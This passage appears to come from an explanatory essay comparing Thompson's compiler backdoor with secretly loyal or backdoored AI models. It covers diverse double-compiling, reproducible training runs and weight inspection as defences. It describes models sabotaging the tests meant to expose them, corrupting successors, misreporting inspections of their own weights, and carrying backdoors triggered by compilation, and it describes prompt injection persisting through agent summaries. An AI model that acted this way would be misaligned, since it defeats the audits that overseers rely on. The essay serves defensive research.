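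If all this fails, a government can limit the damage by buying from several suppliers, so that no single company's systems could carry out a coup. But the suppliers might all use the same company's AI to design their products, and that company could corrupt all of those products. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI from several developers to do the design work as well. Models from different developers could also monitor one another, much as programmers can test a compiler with a second, independent one.

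A single national AI project would remove this protection. It would probably understand secret loyalties far better than any outside auditor, so it would have to audit itself with AI systems that might be disloyal. The altered disassembler in the NYU notes on Thompson poses the same problem. For military systems, Davidson and colleagues also recommend a remote off-switch that people control and that works without a neural network.

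### Deliberate loyalties and accidental goals

Safety researchers have worried for years that an AI might acquire a hidden goal that nobody intended. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* starts from the natural response that secret loyalties are therefore nothing new. This is largely right about how a hidden goal is copied from one model to the next. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a model with an unintended goal influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would have exposed the problem. The cycle involves no human principal, and each generation is more capable than the last.

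The difference matters more for detection. An accidental goal could be almost anything, but a loyalty serves a specific principal, which Kwon and colleagues argue gives defenders a starting point. A tester can list people and organisations with the means and motive to plant one, then check whether a model treats any of them differently from similar ones.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. There are few possible principals. Defenders need to catch a loyalty only once per principal. Different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they can check one another. Developing a way to insert loyalties may also produce a way to detect them. And defenders need to monitor only people's conversations with AI, because an attacker would most likely have to ask an AI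 to do the work.

The last reason is strong for the first loyal generation but weak after that, because later conversations will contain no incriminating request if loyal systems corrupt their successors on their own initiative. The short list of principals also helps less than it seems to. Even when Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew the right name, none of their hand-written methods exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts on any model. Testers working through a list would need to question a model many times about each name, or have access to more than its answers.

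A deliberate loyalty also has an advantage over an accidental goal because someone wants it to succeed. If that person runs the company, they can decide what the auditors see.

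## How far model weights differ from compilers

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a paper on a practical way to counter Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, which checks a compiler using a second, independent one. He proved that the method works in his 2009 doctoral dissertation and explains it on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Whether anything similar could work for AI depends on how closely a model's weights resemble a compiler's binary.

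### Testing one compiler with another

Call the suspect compiler A and the second one T. The tester has A's source code and working binaries of both. Bruce Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, breaks the test into four compilations, each of A's source:

1. A compiles the source, producing binary X.
2. T compiles the source, producing binary Y.
3. X compiles the source, producing binary V.
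4. Y compiles the source, producing binary W.

X and Y contain different machine code because different compilers made them. But both are translations of A's source, so they should behave identically, and V and W should match bit for bit. If A carries Thompson's backdoor, A puts it into X, and X puts it into V. Y and W stay clean because A had no part in making them. With the compilers from Cox's run, V would be visibly larger than W.

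Several readers of Schneier's post objected that two compilers never produce the same code. Wheeler lists this objection as a common misconception, because the test never compares A's output with T's. T can even produce code for a different kind of processor. It also doesn't matter if T is very slow, because it has so little to compile. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small, maliciously altered Lisp compiler.

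A match between V and W shows that A inserts nothing when it compiles itself. Wheeler's version is stricter because it compares W with A's original binary. A match then proves that A's source accurately describes the binary people are using. Someone still has to read that source and decide whether it is harmless.

The proof assumes that T does not carry the same backdoor as A. T can be malicious in other ways, as long as they do not affect how it compiles A. The tester chooses T, possibly long after the attack, so the attacker would have had to corrupt every compiler the tester might pick. Schneier suggests using a compiler from a different era or platform that shares no ancestor with A.

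The test also needs reproducible builds. If A produced slightly different output each time, V and W would differ even without a backdoor. Cox notes that binaries often include the current time, the directory or the user's name, and developers have to remove all of these for the comparison to be meaningful.

No compiler in Go's build chain has to compile itself, which allows another check. Anyone can start from Go 1.4, the version written in C, rebuild each later release in turn, and compare the latest with the official one. The Go project ran this check on the Go tools in one version of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, without using Ubuntu. The chain depends on the C compiler that builds Go 1.4, but a tester who distrusts that compiler can repeat the process with another.

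### Training data in place of source code

A model's closest equivalent to source code is everything that went into its training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers, the software tools and the hardware. If a developer releases only some of these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check where its weights came from. Hatta therefore proposes reproducible builds for AI, in which anyone who starts from the declared inputs gets the same weights, bit for bit.

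A model that passed such a check would still be harder to trust than a compiler that passed Wheeler's. A programmer can work out what the compiler will do by reading its source, but nobody can work out what a model will do by reading the hundreds of billions of tokens it was trained on.

Rebuilding a model from its declared data and getting identical weights would show that nobody had secretly added data or edited the weights, which matters a great deal if the suspect is an insider. But it would not show that the declared data is harmless. If the data contained poisoned documents, an exact rebuild would reproduce the backdoor. It would also reproduce a trait transmitted through lists of numbers in the data.

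### Repeating a training run exactly

Training does not repeat exactly by default, because computers round most results when they calculate with fractions, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, which chips split up and add in parallel, often in an order that varies between runs. *DASH* (2026) reports that this variation changed gradients, which determine how each training step adjusts the weights, by around 0.0001 between otherwise identical runs. With a fixed order, the gradients were identical.

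Developers have their own reason to remove these differences: a run that repeats exactly is much easier to debug. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its software gives identical results throughout training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use bitwise comparison to locate faults in production training runs.

Estimates of the overhead vary with what has to stay the same. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed for routines that fix the order of operations when a model answers users. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which NVIDIA's Megatron Core software adds only 2% overhead for repeating a training run on an identical set-up.

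An outside auditor may not have the same chips as the developer, and matching results across different chips is harder. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens so that anyone could replay any of its 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer. The auditor compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the result, with the published one. To make results match across chips, the training software fixes the order of every sum and, where chips behave differently, follows the least capable one. For example, Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes all the others do the same.

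This made training about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, the team used a tenth as much training data as a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, and their model scored lower on most benchmarks. The whole run is also too long for one auditor to replay on one machine, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to check individual steps. Together, the auditors would need to check nearly every step, because replaying a random 1% of the steps gives only a 1% chance of catching a single altered one.

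Rhyner and colleagues found a method, CertiSum, that needs less computation for models that train with four-bit numbers, each of which is a small whole number times a power of two. Training mostly consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. If the whole numbers are aₖ and bₖ, no partial sum can be larger than S = Σ|aₖbₖ|, whatever the order. The chip adds with 24 significant bits, so if S is below 2²⁴, it never has to round and every order gives the same answer. CertiSum quickly calculates an upper limit for S. If the limit is low enough, it keeps the chip's result. Otherwise, it redoes the sum exactly.

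With this method, 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. With the chip makers' own software, the losses (a measure of prediction error) on the two chips differed from the first step onward, typically by about 1%. At the larger input sizes, CertiSum made each training step 11.8–60.5% slower than the same set-up without exact arithmetic.

A company can now afford to repeat its own training exactly to check it, and outsiders can do so at a small scale. Most outsiders still can't repeat the training of the largest models. Hatta considers it unrealistic, at 2026 prices, to demand full reproduction of a trillion-parameter model, and suggests that third parties rebuild samples of the training run instead. Outsiders would also need the training data, which companies rarely release.

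### A second team's model

Diverse double-compiling works because a programming language defines what a program means. Any correct C compiler, even one developed independently of A, will turn A's source into a program that behaves as the source prescribes. Training data doesn't define a single correct model in this way, so two teams that start from different random weights will get different models from the same data.

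Testers can therefore compare only how the two models behave, and only on the inputs they think to try, which is a poor way to find a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. Wheeler's test avoids this problem by compiling twice, so that testers can compare two files, V and W, instead of the behavior of X and Y. Giving two models the same task doesn't help in the same way, because even two models without backdoors will often write different programs or give an essay different grades.

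An exact comparison is possible again if the second team repeats the first team's run on its own software and chips, with the same data and starting weights. The matching results from AMD and NVIDIA chips are a small example. If one company's chips had altered the weights, the results would have differed. But Rhyner and colleagues supplied the exact arithmetic for both, so an alteration to that arithmetic could have affected both equally.

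OPEN-1B has a similar weakness, because its arithmetic comes from a proprietary library owned by Gensyn, the company that trained the model. An auditor who replays a step with that library is relying on Gensyn's own software to check Gensyn's work. A second, independently written library that followed the same rules would be much closer to Wheeler's compiler T.

### Descent and copying

Unlike a compiler that compiles itself, which always comes from its predecessor, a model trained from scratch does not come from an earlier model. In that respect it resembles Go 1.4, which started a new chain of compilers.

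The link returns when earlier models help with the data, the code or the grading, which can happen even in a very open project. One of OPEN-1B's data sources is a set of web pages that a classifier, itself a trained model, scored for educational value. Donaghy and colleagues kept pages with a score of at least 3, roughly a quarter of the total. If someone had corrupted the classifier to favour certain pages, every replayed step would still match, because the replay starts from data the classifier has already filtered.

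Hatta proposes a signed, unalterable log of every intermediate version of a model and all the data and code the system produces to improve itself. Ideally, any training code the system rewrote would also have to give reproducible results. Hatta calls this an open research problem, and no existing design clearly achieves it.

A model usually influences its successor less than a compiler does, because a compiler produces every byte of its successor's binary. If a model writes only some of the training data, the rest of the data dilutes its influence. A model that writes most of the code and also grades the answers has more control, but people can still read the code.

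Compilers and AI models also differ in how a backdoor can copy itself. Thompson's code could recognise only exact lines of text. A commenter on Schneier's post argued that no rigged compiler can recognise programs in languages not yet invented, so a tester could escape it by running a compiler written in a new language. A new language would not stop a capable AI model, which can often understand code it has never seen.

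A disposition that a model trains into its successor may change in the process. A copying error helped expose Thompson's backdoor at Bell Labs by making the compiler grow. A similar error would not make a model's file larger, because models with the same design and number format take up the same amount of space regardless of their training. A capable model might also test its successor and correct any errors.

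### Inspecting the weights

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, Itay Yona applies Thompson's moral to model weights. A neural network can implement almost any function, including a backdoor, so anyone who can change the weights can plant one, even in an otherwise well-behaved model. Yona concludes that defenders need to learn to reverse-engineer networks.

A corrupted compiler could also corrupt the disassembler. In a closing note, Yona concedes that an AI system is unlikely to be able to hide its weights from a defender in a similar way for the foreseeable future. Schneier wrote in 2006 that Thompson's compiler did corrupt the disassembler. Nothing in the code that Cox published does this, although Thompson did not keep the buggy version that was discovered at Bell Labs.

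A defender can copy a model's weight file to another machine and read the numbers with a simple program that the model had no part in writing. The model does nothing unless someone runs it, so it cannot interfere with this reading.

The numbers mean little without analysis, though, and AI tools increasingly do that work by writing the inspection software, summarising the results and reading the transcripts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped write the software for CertiSum, though Rhyner and colleagues reviewed the code. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier (2025) argue that an AI system cannot verify its own integrity, because the verification relies on the same corrupted mechanisms. If a compromised model inspects its own weights, or those of a successor it helped to train, it could misreport their contents without changing the file, with much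 the same effect as a corrupted disassembler.

Wheeler's approach suggests using a second, independent inspector as a remedy. Some tools are simple enough for a person to write without help, such as a program that calculates a hash, or the 2024 detector that subtracted one set of activations from another. Like compiler T, which can be slow and basic, they don't need to do much. For analysis that does need AI, the defender can use models from several developers, but these may be less independent than they look, because developers collect much of their training data from the same web and the same poisoned documents could reach all of them.

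### Where Thompson's problem returns

AI models also go through ordinary compilers. Before putting a model into use, a company often compiles it into fast instructions for a particular chip. The compiler rearranges the arithmetic, which changes the results very slightly. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* that an attacker can exploit these changes to make a model that behaves normally before compilation but has a working backdoor afterwards. Four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with the uncompiled models.

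The compilers in these experiments were standard and unmodified, so the attacker had tampered only with the model. Thompson instead altered the compiler and left the source code clean. In both cases, reviewers make the mistake of checking one version and running another. Testing the compiled model would avoid this mistake, but testers would still have to find the trigger. A compiler that kept every result bit-for-bit identical would leave the attacker nothing to exploit, but it would have to give up some of the rearranging that makes compiled models fast.

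Thompson's lecture also comes up in discussions of AI agents, which read web pages and documents, run programs and keep a record of what they have done. An attacker can hide instructions in something an agent reads, and the agent may follow them. If the agent then summarises its work for later use, the summary can preserve the instructions. Raghavan and Schneier call this Thompson's attack "all over again".

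It copies itself, but its resemblance to Thompson's backdoor is loose because its instructions are in text that a person could find and delete. Raghavan and Schneier also write that each stage of training compounds earlier compromises. That claim goes further than the evidence, since safety training removed the backdoor from Anthropic's smallest sleeper agents.

Herb Sutter (2025), a C++ specialist, writes in *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and "trusting trust"* about being comfortable with AI agents writing tests in bulk, but will not commit any other AI-written code until Sutter or a trusted expert has reviewed it in detail and fully understands it.

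Thompson said that no amount of reading source code would protect against a backdoored compiler, whose output is a binary that few people read. A coding agent writes source code, so a reviewer could find a backdoor it adds. That only helps if someone reviews the code, and people at the leading AI companies already read very little of what their agents do. Review also fails if the agent compiles the program itself and delivers a backdoored binary alongside clean source. Someone would then have to rebuild the program from that source on a separate machine and compare the two binaries.
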